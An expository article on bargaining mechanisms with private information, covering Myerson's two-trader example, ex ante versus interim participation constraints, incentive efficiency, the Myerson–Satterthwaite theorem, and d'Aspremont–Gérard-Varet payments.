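# Committing to a bargaining mechanism before private information arrives

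## Private information and the moment of agreement

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for people who each know something the others do not. The owner of a house knows the lowest price she would take, a buyer knows the most he would pay, and neither gains by announcing the figure. Leonid Hurwicz founded the field in 1960 by proposing to treat markets and other institutions as systems in which people send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a background paper for the economics prize that Hurwicz shared with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, surveys the work that followed. Some of that work shows that private information can keep two parties from a deal that would benefit both, and that in many such cases no voluntary procedure can prevent the loss.

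Many of the proofs assume that each party already knows its private information when it decides whether to take part. In practice, parties often agree before they learn it. Business partners, for instance, may settle the terms of a future split years before either knows what the firm will be worth to them when they separate.

### Two traders and a shared prior

In his prize lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) worked through an example small enough to check by hand. A seller owns one object, which is worth either $0 or $80 to him and either $20 or $100 to the only potential buyer. Each trader knows their own value and, whatever it is, thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely.

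In economics, a party's *type* is everything it knows privately that matters to the deal, which here is just how much it values the object. Myerson calls a trader "weak" if he or she would trade at many prices (the $0 seller, the $100 buyer) and "strong" if he or she would trade at few (the $80 seller, the $20 buyer). The four combinations of types are equally likely, and in three of them the buyer values the object more than the seller does. *Efficient trade*, in which the object always ends up with whoever values it more, would therefore mean a sale three times out of four. The traders' combined gain would be $100 when both are weak and $20 when exactly one is, an average of $35 per encounter.

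Both traders start from the same odds, and both know it. This assumption, the shared *prior*, comes from Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. Harsanyi wanted to avoid an infinite regress of guesses. A firm that sets its price against a rival's has to guess the rival's costs, then the rival's guess about the firm's costs, and so on. He replaced these guesses with one imaginary lottery, in which nature draws every player's type. All the players know the odds, and each sees only part of the result.

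The lottery is an analytical device, and it works even if the players never lived through a time before the draw. But they can sign a contract before the draw only if there was such a time. Someone who has owned a painting for twenty years probably already knows what it is worth to her, so it is too late for her to agree to anything before finding out.

Myerson makes two simplifying assumptions about money. First, preferences are quasilinear, meaning that a trader's payoff is the value of the object, if he or she ends up with it, plus any cash received or minus any cash paid. The buyer therefore loses exactly as much from paying a dollar as the seller gains from receiving it, so the price divides the gains from trade without changing their total. Second, both traders are risk-neutral, so they value a 50% chance of $10 as much as a certain $5.

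### Why splitting the difference fails

Suppose a mediator offers to take confidential reports of the traders' values and recommend a sale whenever the buyer's reported value exceeds the seller's, at a price halfway between the two reports. A fixed rule like this, which turns reports into an outcome and payments, is called a *mechanism*, or decision rule.

| | Buyer reports $20 (strong) | Buyer reports $100 (weak) |
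|---|---|---|
| **Seller reports $80 (strong)** | No sale | Sale at $90 |
| **Seller reports $0 (weak)** | Sale at $10 | Sale at $50 |

If all traders reported honestly, trade under this plan would be efficient and no trader would ever lose by the deal. The plan would also have *budget balance*, meaning that the parties' payments sum to zero and no outsider has to put money in.

A weak seller who expects the buyer to tell the truth does better by lying. If he admits that the object is worth nothing to him, he sells for $10 to a strong buyer or $50 to a weak one, for an expected profit of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = $30. If he claims a value of $80 instead, he loses the sale to the strong buyer but gets $90 from the weak one, for an expected profit of 0.5 × 90 = $45. A weak buyer has the same incentive to understate his value. Strong traders have no reason to lie, since a seller with a true value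 of $80 who claimed $0 would sell at a loss.

A mechanism is *incentive compatible* when honest reporting is each party's best choice as long as the others are honest. Splitting the difference is not incentive compatible, because a party can gain $15 by misreporting. An incentive-compatible mechanism must give the weak seller at least as much as he could get by posing as strong, and economists call this unavoidable gain an *information rent*. The weak buyer must receive one too, and under budget balance both rents must come out of the gains from trade.

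Myerson also worked out what rational traders would do under the plan, given that they will not both be honest. In one equilibrium (a pattern of behavior in which neither trader gains by changing strategy alone), the seller always claims to be strong and the buyer tells the truth. The object then sells at $90 whenever the buyer is weak, and the average joint gain is $30 out of a possible $35. A second equilibrium reverses the roles. In the third, each weak trader claims to be strong 60 percent of the time. Sales then happen in only 36 percent of encounters, compared with 75 percent under efficient trade, and the average joint gain drops to $20.

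The same thing happens when values can fall anywhere in a range. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives an example in which values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The traders name prices simultaneously, and a sale takes place at the midpoint if the bid exceeds the ask. In the simplest equilibrium, most sellers ask for more than their value and most buyers bid less than theirs. A seller with a value of 0.30 asks 0.45 and a buyer with a value of 0.50 bids about 0.42, so they miss a worthwhile sale. The traders make a deal only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter of the range.

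A cleverer procedure might do better, such as one with several rounds of offers or a penalty for haggling. There are endlessly many candidates, but the *revelation principle* lets economists set nearly all of them aside. An incentive-compatible mechanism can reach any outcome that people reach by acting strategically under some procedure, because a mediator can ask each person for the truth and then make whatever bluff that person would have chosen. In the first equilibrium above, the seller always bluffs, so the mediator can ignore his report and offer the object to the buyer at $90. Nobody has a reason to lie under that rule, and the results are identical.

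The principle depends heavily on a rule-maker who cannot breach the contract, as Rasmusen (2005) argues in *Mechanism Design and Post-Contractual Hidden Knowledge*. A trader who admits to being weak reveals information that could be used against them, so they will admit it only if the rule is sure to hold. The principle also depends on a known prior. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, considers rules for a buyer and a seller that must perform well whatever the odds over their values. Picking one of the two at random to name a take-it-or-leave-it price secures at least half of the gains that the best rule tailored to the odds would deliver, whereas no mechanism in which traders report honestly can guarantee any fixed fraction of those gains.

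### Three moments at which a party can consent

So far the traders have simply turned up. A *participation constraint* is the requirement that a party expects to do at least as well inside the mechanism as outside it, and its force depends on when the party is free to refuse. The order of events is always the same:

1. **Ex ante.** Nobody knows any type, only the odds. *The parties can sign here.*
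2. **Interim.** Each party has learned its own type and still has only odds for the other's. *The parties can sign here instead.*
3. **Reports.** Each party tells the mediator a type, true or false, and the mechanism fixes the outcome.
4. **Ex post.** All the types are known. *If the rules allow it, a party can still refuse the result here.*

Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026), in *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade*, use the first two of these dates in the standard way. Under interim participation, every type of every agent must expect not to lose. Under ex ante participation, each agent must expect not to lose before learning its type, so a good prospect for one type can offset a bad prospect for another. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences uses the terms differently in its worked example of trade, where it calls a constraint on traders who already know their own values "ex ante" rather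 than the usual "interim".

The difference becomes clear if the $90 rule also requires the seller to pay the buyer a flat $10 for signing, whether or not a sale follows. The payment does not depend on anyone's report, so each trader still does best by reporting honestly. The budget still balances because the money passes from one trader to the other.

| When the parties may refuse | What the seller expects | What the buyer expects | Do both accept? |
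|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | $15 | $15 | Yes |
| Interim | $35 if weak, a loss of $5 if strong | $20 if weak, $10 if strong | Not if the seller is strong |
| Ex post | A loss of $10 whenever the buyer is strong | Never a loss | Not if the buyer is strong |

Before the draw, the rule splits the $30 average gain evenly, so both traders have good reason to sign. Once the seller learns that the object is worth $80 to him, he declines, because under the same rule he would have to pay a $10 fee with certainty for a 50% chance of a $10 profit.

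The three requirements get stricter as the date gets later. A rule that never leaves anyone worse off ex post also leaves no one worse off in expectation at the interim stage, and a rule that every type accepts at the interim stage is acceptable on average beforehand. Parties who sign early can therefore choose from every rule that informed parties would accept, and from others. The distinction matters because the best-known impossibility theorem about trade, which Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published in 1983, assumes that parties consent at the interim stage. How good a rule looks also depends on the date, and *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) defines efficiency relative to that date.

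### An early signature does not produce honest reports

Signing before they learn their types does not free traders from the problem of private information, because they still report their types after learning them. A seller who signed the split-the-difference plan a year ago and has just discovered that he is weak still gets $30 if he tells the truth and $45 if he lies. He must accept the mediator's ruling, but the agreement cannot force him to report his value truthfully, because nobody else can observe it.

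Rasmusen notes that when a contract is signed before the private information arrives, the agent has only one participation constraint, however many types he could turn out to be. The contract must still satisfy all the honesty constraints.

In his example, an employer hires a worker before either knows whether conditions will be good or bad, which are equally likely. The worker then learns the conditions and reports them to the employer, who cannot check the report. The same effort produces three times as much in good conditions. The employer's best contract sets an output of 4.5 and a wage of about 2.36 if the worker reports good conditions, and an output of 0.5 and a wage of about 0.14 if he reports bad ones. After subtracting the cost of his effort, the worker gains 0.11 in good conditions and loses 0.11 in bad ones, so he breaks even on average and is just willing to sign.

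The worker's payoff has to be 0.22 higher in the good case than in the bad one. With any smaller gap, a worker in good conditions would report bad ones to get the easier target. The gap is the same whether he signs before or after learning the conditions, but to get the same outputs the employer would have to pay him more if he signed after. A worker who already knew the conditions would refuse any contract that left him below zero in the bad case, so the employer would have to raise his payoff there to zero and give him the full 0.22 in the good case. Because he signs before learning them, he accepts a loss in the bad case in exchange for a gain in the good one, and on average his information rent disappears.

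That contract also needs some way to stop the worker from quitting when conditions turn out bad, because he would then be better off leaving. The strong seller who promised a $10 fee is in the same position. Agreeing early helps only if the agreement still binds a party who later learns that the deal is bad for his or her type.

Economists have long studied the question of when to commit. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, compared agents who settle on a mechanism before they observe their private information with agents who settle on one afterwards. The second group has an added difficulty because bargaining over the mechanism can reveal what each side knows. For example, a seller who objects to the $10 fee more or less reveals that he is strong.

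Myerson's two traders have the same incentive to misreport whether they sign before or after learning their types, but the set of rules they would both accept is larger if they sign before.

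## Six meanings of an efficient rule

Traders who sign before they know their types have more rules to choose from, and they need a way to rank them. Economists usually call an arrangement efficient if no available alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. With private information, two parts of that definition are ambiguous. "Better off" could refer to payoffs ex ante, interim or ex post, and the "available" alternatives could include every physically and financially possible rule or only the incentive-compatible ones. Holmstrom and Myerson compared the six resulting concepts of efficiency.

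| Date of evaluation | Alternatives include all feasible rules | Alternatives include only incentive-compatible rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Ex ante** | Ex ante classical efficiency | Ex ante incentive efficiency |
| **Interim** | Interim classical efficiency | Interim incentive efficiency |
| **Ex post** | Ex post classical efficiency | Ex post incentive efficiency |

### Payoffs at three dates

Let s be the seller's type, b the buyer's type, and d(s, b) the outcome that rule d assigns to those two reports. Write u(x, s) for the value of an outcome x to a seller of type s. Before anyone learns anything, the seller is of type s with probability p(s), and once he knows that he is, he believes that the buyer is of type b with probability p(b | s). If both traders report honestly, the seller's payoff can be written in three ways:

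- Ex post, it is u(d(s, b), s).
- Interim, it is U(d | s) = Σ p(b | s) · u(d(s, b), s), summed over the buyer's possible types.
- Ex ante, it is U(d) = Σ p(s) · U(d | s), summed over the seller's own possible types.

The buyer's payoffs have the same form. A rule d′ *dominates* d at a given date if no payoff calculated at that date is lower under d′ and at least one is higher. A rule is efficient at that date if no permitted rule dominates it. With two traders and two types each, checking dominance requires comparing two payoffs ex ante (one for each trader), four at the interim date (one for each type of each trader) and eight ex post (one for each trader in each combination of types).

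Incentive compatibility uses the interim formula. For every true type s and every false report s′, the seller must find that

Σ p(b | s) · u(d(s, b), s) ≥ Σ p(b | s) · u(d(s′, b), s).

This condition makes honesty an equilibrium, but Palfrey and Srivastava (1989) point out in *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information* that other equilibria may have worse results. They prove that a more elaborate procedure can remove the unwanted equilibria when there are at least three participants, each participant's preferences depend only on the outcome and their own information, and participants avoid any strategy that is never better and sometimes worse than another. All six concepts judge a rule by its honest equilibrium.

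The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences defines incentive efficiency differently, as maximizing some weighted sum of the parties' expected payoffs subject to the honesty constraints. The later the rule is evaluated, the more the weights can depend on the traders' types. Ex ante, each trader has a single weight. At the interim date, a weak seller and a strong seller can have different weights. Ex post, a trader's weight can also depend on the other trader's type. *Robust Efficient Decision Rules* (Čopič 2017) uses weights of this last kind.

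### Why more rules pass at a later date

Suppose that every combination of types has some chance of occurring and that d′ dominates d ex post, meaning that nobody does worse under d′ in any combination and somebody does better in at least one. Averaging over the other party's types cannot reverse this, so d′ also dominates d at the interim date. Averaging again, over each party's own types, shows that d′ dominates d ex ante. A rule is efficient at a given date if no other rule dominates it at that date, so ex ante efficiency implies interim efficiency, which implies ex post efficiency.

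The reverse implications do not hold. For example, a rule can be efficient ex post but inefficient at the interim date, when each person knows only their own information. Two risk-averse people each privately toss a coin and report the result. Under their rule, one pays the other $10 if the reports match and receives $10 if they differ. Neither gains by lying, because the odds are 50-50 whatever they report. The rule is efficient ex post because any change to the payment would cost one of them exactly what it gave the other. But at the interim date, both would rather cancel the bet, whichever way their own coin fell.

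The ordering also holds only for a fixed set of alternatives. A rule can be ex ante efficient among incentive-compatible rules and still miss worthwhile trades, so that it is not classically efficient at any date. In Myerson's trading example, the three classical concepts are all equivalent to efficient trade. If a rule misses a worthwhile sale, another rule could make the sale and split the gain, leaving both traders better off by all three measures. The date of evaluation matters in that example only when the choice is limited to incentive-compatible rules.

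Ex post incentive efficiency is the least used of the six concepts. Čopič writes that Holmstrom and Myerson defined it and then discarded it. They reasoned that all information is public by the ex post date, so nobody has anything left to lie about and the alternatives need not be limited to incentive-compatible rules. Ordinary Pareto efficiency would then be the right test.

Čopič objects that a rule that is not incentive compatible is not a real alternative, however good its results would be. It does not describe how people would behave in equilibrium under any institution, so workable rules should not be judged against it. He uses "ex post" to describe the strictness of the constraints, which require honesty to be each party's best choice whatever the other parties' types turn out to be. This version is useful when the parties have no agreed odds, because they then cannot calculate an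 ex ante or interim payoff. Where the odds are known, as they are for Myerson's traders, Holmstrom and Myerson's reason for setting the concept aside seems sound.

### Three voluntary plans for the same traders

Myerson's example shows how the interim and ex ante tests can give different results. The seller values the object at $0 (weak) or $80 (strong), and the buyer values it at $100 (weak) or $20 (strong). Myerson considers plans in which two weak traders always trade at $50 and two strong traders never trade. When one trader is weak and the other strong, they trade with probability q, and the weak one makes a profit of y if they trade. So a weak seller sells to a strong buyer at a price of y, and a strong seller sells to a weak buyer at 100 − y.

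A strong trader will take part only if y is at most $20, because a weak and a strong trader have just $20 to share. A weak trader who reports honestly expects 0.5 × q × y + 0.5 × 50. By posing as strong, the same trader would expect 0.5 × q × (100 − y). Honesty is the better choice only if

q ≤ 25 / (50 − y).

The more a strong trader earns from a deal, the more tempting it is for a weak one to imitate him. The mediator can offset this temptation only by randomly calling off some of the deals between weak and strong traders. Setting y at $20, $10 and $0, with q as high as possible without giving traders a reason to lie, gives three plans.

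| Chance that a weak and a strong trader make a deal | Price a strong seller receives | Price a strong buyer pays | Strong type expects | Weak type expects | Ex ante average per trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | $80 | $20 | $0 | $33.33 | $16.67 |
| 5/8 | $90 | $10 | $3.13 | $28.13 | $15.63 |
| 1/2 | $100 | $0 | $5 | $25 | $15 |

All three plans are interim incentive-efficient, and a short calculation shows why. Let W be what a weak trader expects and S what a strong trader expects. A weak trader who poses as strong makes the same deals at the same prices as a strong one, but gains $80 more from each, because a weak seller gives up an object worth $80 less to him and a weak buyer gets one worth $80 more. Since those deals happen with probability q/2, honesty requires W to exceed S by at least 40q. The traders' combined average gain, which equals W + S, is at most 25 + 10q. Eliminating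 q from these two conditions leaves

3W + 5S ≤ 100.

Each of the three plans meets this limit exactly, so no incentive-compatible plan can raise one type's payoff without lowering the other's. Myerson confirms that the plans are still efficient when the mediator can treat the buyer and seller differently. The limit does not depend on the traders' right to refuse, because any rule that was better for every type would also be acceptable to every type.

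The three plans differ in value ex ante. Along the limit, an extra $3 for the strong type costs the weak type $5, so a trader who is equally likely to be either type wants the strong type to get as little as possible. In a voluntary plan, the strong type must get at least zero. The 5/6 plan, which gives the strong type zero, is therefore ex ante incentive-efficient. Myerson uses that label on the assumption that the participation constraints apply. If the traders could also bind a strong type to an expected loss, a plan with fully efficient trade would do better.

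Traders who already know their types might well choose a different plan. Myerson had earlier extended John Nash's bargaining solution, a formula for dividing the gains from a deal, to parties with private information. His version selects the 1/2 plan here, which is the best of the three for strong types but the worst on average. Under that plan the traders miss a worthwhile sale in one in four encounters, compared with one in twelve under the 5/6 plan.

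### Ex ante payoffs include insurance

A trader's ex ante payoff is the average of his payoffs across types, weighted by each type's probability. A trader who accepts less as one type in return for more as another is in effect insuring himself against his own type. Myerson's traders are risk-neutral, so they care only about the average. Signing early is worth more to risk-averse traders, because they also gain from having their payoffs evened out.

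*Efficiency and incentive compatibility in differential information economies* (Hahn and Yannelis, 1997) gives an example with two people whose utility is the square root of what they consume. There are three equally likely situations: both hold 10 units of a good, only the first person does, or only the second does. Each sees only their own holding. Suppose they agree that the first person will hand over 2 units whenever he holds 10 and receive 2 units whenever he holds nothing. Before they look at their holdings, this contract raises the first person's expected utility from 2.11 to 2.36 and the second's from 2.11 to 2.57.

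The gain disappears if they look first, because the first person would refuse to sign if he found that he had 10 units, since he could only lose. Even if they sign before looking, the contract would not work, because the first person can lie. If both hold 10 units, he can claim to have nothing, and the second person, who cannot tell the difference, will pay him 2 units instead of receiving 2. Under a classical concept of efficiency, this contract counts as an improvement on no contract even though the parties could not carry it out, while the incentive concepts exclude it from the comparison.

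Early information can also destroy insurance even when nobody can lie. Suppose two farmers have the same square-root utility. One harvests 100 bushels in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, the other does the reverse, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. If they agree in advance to split the harvest, each is sure of 50 bushels, for a utility of 7.07. If a perfect forecast arrives before they sign, the farmer with the good year ahead has no reason to share. Before the forecast, each therefore faces an even chance of 100 bushels or none, for an expected utility of 5. That is equivalent to a certain 25 bushels, 25 fewer than each would get by agreeing in advance.

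Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) asked how much a community of identical traders would pay to learn next year's conditions in advance, and answered "None at all!" In his example, everyone owns 100 units of corn now and will have either 200 or 80 next year, depending on which of two conditions occurs. The news would change the prices of claims to future corn, but everyone would still consume their own corn. A single trader who learned the news in secret could profit by selling claims that were about to become worthless. Early news hurts the farmers more than Hirshleifer's traders because the farmers' risks offset each other, so they could otherwise have insured one another.

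Public information is useful when it can change what people produce. In Hirshleifer's example, each trader can invest a unit of corn that pays off under only one of two possible conditions, and traders who know which condition is coming invest for the right one. Information about types is similarly useful in bargaining, because the parties need it to decide who should have the object. They are best off if it arrives after they commit to a mechanism and before they make that decision.

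### What informed parties can know together

Suppose the mediator has announced the 5/6 plan and both traders turn out to be strong. Each expects to gain nothing from it but $5 from the 1/2 plan, so both would like to switch. But neither knows that the other wants to switch too. Each thinks there is an even chance that the other is weak, and a weak trader would lose $8.33 by switching.

Their agreement is real but not *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Holmstrom and Myerson showed that an incentive-compatible rule is interim incentive-efficient exactly when it can never be common knowledge among the informed parties that another incentive-compatible rule would be better for some of them and worse for none.

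One half of the result is simple. If another rule is better for some types and worse for none, anyone who knows the odds and the two rules can work that out without knowing anyone's type, so this is common knowledge from the start.

The other half concerns preferences that are common knowledge only in certain circumstances. Suppose that each trader can tell from their own type whether the market is in a boom or a slump, and that in a boom every type prefers a new rule to the old one. The mediator could then use the new rule when both traders report a boom, and the old rule otherwise. A trader who falsely reported a slump during a boom would bring back the old rule, under which lying is no better than honesty, and honesty under the new rule is better than either. A trader who falsely reported a boom during a slump would still get the old rule and gain nothing from the lie. The combined rule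 is therefore incentive compatible and dominates the old one, so the old one was not interim incentive-efficient.

In Myerson's example there are no such separate circumstances, because every combination of types is possible. The traders could have common knowledge that they all prefer another plan only if all four types preferred it. *Common certainty and efficiency with incomplete information* (Lee, 2019) extends the result to people whose beliefs do not come from a shared prior, replacing knowledge with certainty. It also shows that checking "self-evident" events, those that everyone is certain of whenever they occur, is enough, and that no smaller class of events would suffice.

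The characterization concerns what the parties know before they discuss a change. A proposal or a vote can reveal information, and informed parties may unanimously reject a rule that passes the interim test, so Holmstrom and Myerson treat durability as a separate property.

### Which date to use, and for whom

Hahn and Yannelis advise accepting that no single definition of efficiency works in every setting. The right definition depends on who is judging the rule and what they can still change.

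A court or regulator that reviews a failed negotiation has ex post information. It may see that a seller with a value of $80 and a buyer with a value of $100 made no deal, and want to order the sale. If it ordered every such sale under the 5/6 plan, weak traders would expect $35 from reporting honestly and $40 from posing as strong, so they would start to lie. The plan keeps reports honest by letting some of these sales fail. To judge whether the parties had a good institution, a reviewer has to assess the whole rule, including the cases that did not come up.

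The interim standard is the natural one for people who already know their types. A strong seller gets nothing from the 5/6 plan, and the $33.33 he would have expected if he had been weak does not help him. He also owns the object and can keep it. Myerson interprets the participation constraints as the property rights each person holds without trading, so a mediator who overrides a strong seller's refusal takes something that belongs to him.

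A legislator or exchange operator, by contrast, writes one rule for many pairs of traders and knows only the odds of each type. The designer should at least meet the interim standard, since otherwise another workable rule would benefit some types and hurt none. Choosing among the rules that meet it is harder. If thousands of pairs use the same rule, the ex ante payoff is also the average gain per trader, and a designer who wants the largest total will choose the 5/6 plan over the 1/2 plan. But if the traders already know their types, this choice favors weak traders over strong ones, who are different people. The insurance argument does not apply to them because they never faced the risk of being the other type, so the designer needs some view about fairness to justify the choice.

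The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences compares French villages, which required unanimous consent to enclose open fields or drain marshland, with English villages, which did not. The English villages took these decisions much earlier, which may partly explain why agricultural productivity grew faster in England between 1600 and 1800. Unanimity protected villagers who knew that drainage was worth little to them, but it also let those who would benefit hold out for a smaller share of the cost. Villagers who chose a voting rule before knowing whose land would gain might have given up the veto, but a villager who already knew that he would lose had good reason to keep it.

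The case for the ex ante standard is strongest when the parties themselves choose the rule and do not yet know their types. Crawford relates this situation to the Coase theorem, the idea that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient arrangement. Two traders who meet before either knows what the object is worth to them can calculate only their ex ante payoffs. Each bears both the good and the bad results of the rule, so neither gains at the expense of someone who was always going to be strong.

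## Why signing first makes efficient trade possible

Two traders who have not yet learned their values can agree on a rule that always gives the object to whoever values it more, and both can expect to gain from it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no such rule is acceptable to every type once the traders know their values. The rule for uninformed traders uses a payment formula from d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979).

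### What the theorem rules out

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when one seller and one buyer bargain over one object, no mechanism can combine efficient trade, incentive compatibility, budget balance and interim participation. It assumes that the traders are risk-neutral and their values are independent. It also assumes that each value lies in a known range, that every value in the range has some chance of occurring, and that the two ranges overlap.

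Any three of the four requirements (efficiency, incentive compatibility, a balanced budget and voluntary participation) can be met together. A rule that forbids all trade fails only efficiency. Splitting the difference between the buyer's value and the seller's cost fails only incentive compatibility, because each side can gain by misreporting. A large enough outside subsidy makes it possible to meet every requirement except a balanced budget. Signing early relaxes the participation requirement, because each party only has to expect a gain before learning its private information.

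By the revelation principle, the theorem covers every bargaining procedure the traders might use. It can fail, however, without the assumption that every value in the range is possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, all equally likely. A fixed price of 2, which either trader may refuse, produces every worthwhile sale. If every value between those extremes has even a small chance of occurring, efficient trade is again impossible.

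### Adding up the rents

The proof is easiest to follow when the buyer's and seller's values are both uniform between 0 and 1. The buyer's value is then higher half the time, by an average of 1/3, so efficient trade creates an expected surplus of 1/6.

Let U(b) be what a buyer with value b expects from an honest, efficient mechanism. He gets the object with probability b, since that is the chance that the seller's value is below his. A buyer whose value is higher by a small amount e could report b instead of the truth. He would face the same odds and the same expected payment, but the object would be worth e more to him whenever he got it. Honesty therefore requires U(b + e) to be at least U(b) + be. The buyer with value b could likewise report b + e, so U(b + e) can be at most U(b) + (b + e)e. As e shrinks, the two limits meet, and U must rise at exactly the rate b. This gives

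U(b) = U(0) + b²/2.

The buyer's information rent is the average of b²/2, which is 1/6. The seller's rent is calculated the same way. A seller with value s sells with probability 1 − s, so he must expect to gain (1 − s)²/2 more than a seller with value 1 does, and this also averages 1/6.

Since no money enters or leaves, the traders' expected payoffs must add up to the surplus:

1/6 = 1/6 + 1/6 + (payoff of the buyer with value 0) + (payoff of the seller with value 1).

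Those two types must therefore lose 1/6 between them. If every type has to break even, the rents total 1/3, but the trade produces only 1/6. The argument doesn't depend on a particular price or payment formula, so no choice of payments can avoid this conclusion.

Each rent is as large as the whole surplus because a buyer truthfully reports whether a sale is worthwhile only if he receives the full extra gain that a higher value creates. Likewise, the seller must receive the full extra gain that a lower cost creates. The surplus from the sale is not enough to pay both rents.

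For other odds, Myerson and Satterthwaite give the missing amount as an integral. Let F(t) be the chance that the seller's value is below t and G(t) the chance that the buyer's is. The smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade voluntary is

∫ F(t) · (1 − G(t)) dt,

taken from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest. The expression inside the integral is the chance that t lies between the two values, so that both traders would gain from a sale at that price. Taken over all prices, the same integral gives the entire expected surplus, so the shortfall is the part of the surplus that arises where the ranges overlap. If the seller's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the buyer's between 0.5 and 1.5, the surplus is about 0.52 and the shortfall about 0.27. If the ranges do not overlap and the buyer's is the higher one, the shortfall is zero, and any fixed price between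 them works.

### The best that informed traders can do

Similar accounting shows which sales informed traders have to give up. In the uniform example, suppose a rule allows a sale between a buyer with value b and a seller with value s. Buyers with higher values, a share 1 − b of all buyers, can then pose as this buyer, and sellers with lower values, a share s of all sellers, can pose as this seller. Allowing the sale therefore adds b − s to the gains and (1 − b) + s to the rents. If g is the gap b − s, the added rents are 1 − g, so the sale's gains cover them only when g is at least 1/2.

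Sales with wide gaps can subsidize sales with narrower ones, as long as the average gap among completed sales is at least 1/2. Efficient trade does not meet this condition, because its average gap is only 1/3. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the voluntary mechanism with the largest average gain for the traders results in a sale whenever the gap is at least 1/4, the cutoff at which the average gap is exactly 1/2. The simultaneous-offer procedure described earlier achieves this in its simplest equilibrium.

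The expected gain is 9/64, about 84% of the surplus. Traders lose 44% of the worthwhile sales but only 16% of the gains, because the lost sales are the ones with the smallest gains.

### A payment that needs only one promise from each side

Traders who sign before learning their values only need to break even on average. The honesty constraints are unchanged, so the buyer with value 0 and the seller with value 1 must still lose a combined 1/6. But these losses no longer prevent agreement, and the traders have a surplus of 1/6 to share.

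The parties need a payment that gives everyone a reason to report honestly and balances the budget. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's approach charges or pays each person for the average effect of their report on everyone else, calculated from the known odds. Economists call this an *expected-externality payment*.

In the uniform example, a buyer who reports b takes the object from any seller with a value below b. This costs the seller b²/2 on average, so the buyer pays that amount. A seller who reports s gives the object to any buyer with a value above s. This is worth (1 − s²)/2 to the buyer on average, so the seller receives that amount. With only two traders, both payments go from the buyer to the seller, so the budget balances.

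The total is 1/2 + (b² − s²)/2, which is more than a buyer would agree to, since he would lose 1/6 on average. The seller can fix this by returning a flat sum. In a companion paper, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, show that such side payments do not disturb honesty or budget balance. If the seller returns 1/4, the buyer pays

1/4 + (b² − s²)/2.

The buyer pays this whether or not he gets the object. A seller with a value of 0.3 and a buyer with a value of 0.5 now trade, and the buyer pays 0.33. They missed this worthwhile sale when they bargained by naming prices. If the values are swapped, the seller keeps the object and the buyer still pays 0.17. If the buyer's value is 0.1 and the seller's is 0.9, the seller pays the buyer 0.15.

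To check honesty, suppose a buyer with value b reports r. He gets the object with probability r. His expected payment is r²/2 + 1/12, because the average of s²/2 is 1/6. His expected gain is therefore

br − r²/2 − 1/12 = b²/2 − 1/12 − (b − r)²/2.

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r equals b. A seller with value s who reports r expects (1 − s)²/2 − 1/12 − (s − r)²/2, so he also does best by reporting honestly. Each trader's expected gain, averaged over all values, is 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12, so together they get the whole expected surplus of 1/6.

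Some buyers and sellers will regret having signed once they learn their values. A buyer expects to lose if his value is below about 0.41, because b²/2 is then less than 1/12. A seller expects to lose if his value is above about 0.59. In about 65% of encounters, at least one of the two would refuse to go on. The buyer with the lowest possible value and the seller with the highest each expect to lose 1/12, and their combined loss equals the 1/6 shortfall in the theorem.

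The flat part of the payment determines how the traders split the surplus, but it doesn't affect who gets the object. At 1/6 the buyer expects all of the surplus, and at 1/3 the seller does. At any figure in between, both expect to gain from signing.

Early signing raises the average gain per trader from about 0.070 under the best voluntary mechanism to about 0.083, an improvement of nearly a fifth. But it requires about two-fifths of the types on each side to go through with a deal they would rather leave.

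### When one trader hears the other's report

The calculation assumes reports are confidential. Suppose the seller learns that the buyer reported 0.5. If he claims the object is worth nothing to him, he sells it and collects 0.375. If he claims it is worth a little over 0.5, he keeps it and collects almost 0.25. He will therefore sell only if his true value is below 0.125, although a sale is worthwhile whenever that value is below 0.5.

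Having the traders move in sequence avoids this problem. The seller names a price p, and the buyer decides whether to buy. The buyer also pays the seller a bonus of (1 − p)²/2, which is the average profit buyers make at that price, and the seller pays the buyer a flat 1/12. Raising the price now reduces the seller's bonus by as much as it reduces buyers' average profit, so he does best by naming his true value. The buyer then buys whenever his own value is higher. Each type of each trader has the same expected payoff as in the confidential version, and the buyer no longer needs to know the odds to choose well.

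### Certain trade for Myerson's two types

The same change solves the problem in the case where each trader has two possible types. In the best voluntary plan, a weak trader earns $20 on a deal with a strong one, and the mediator calls off one such deal in six. Myerson's $20 limit, which keeps strong traders willing to take part, no longer applies once the traders have signed.

Raising the weak trader's profit makes honesty more attractive. At a profit of $25, the mediator no longer has to call off any deals, and the prices are as follows:

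| | Buyer is strong ($20) | Buyer is weak ($100) |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller is strong ($80)** | No sale | Sale at $75 |
| **Seller is weak ($0)** | Sale at $25 | Sale at $50 |

A weak seller who tells the truth expects 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 50 = $37.50. If he poses as strong, he sells only to a weak buyer, at $75, and again expects $37.50, so he has no reason to lie. A strong seller has a 0.5 chance of meeting a weak buyer, and must then sell for $5 less than the object is worth to him, so he expects to lose $2.50. The buyer's figures are the same.

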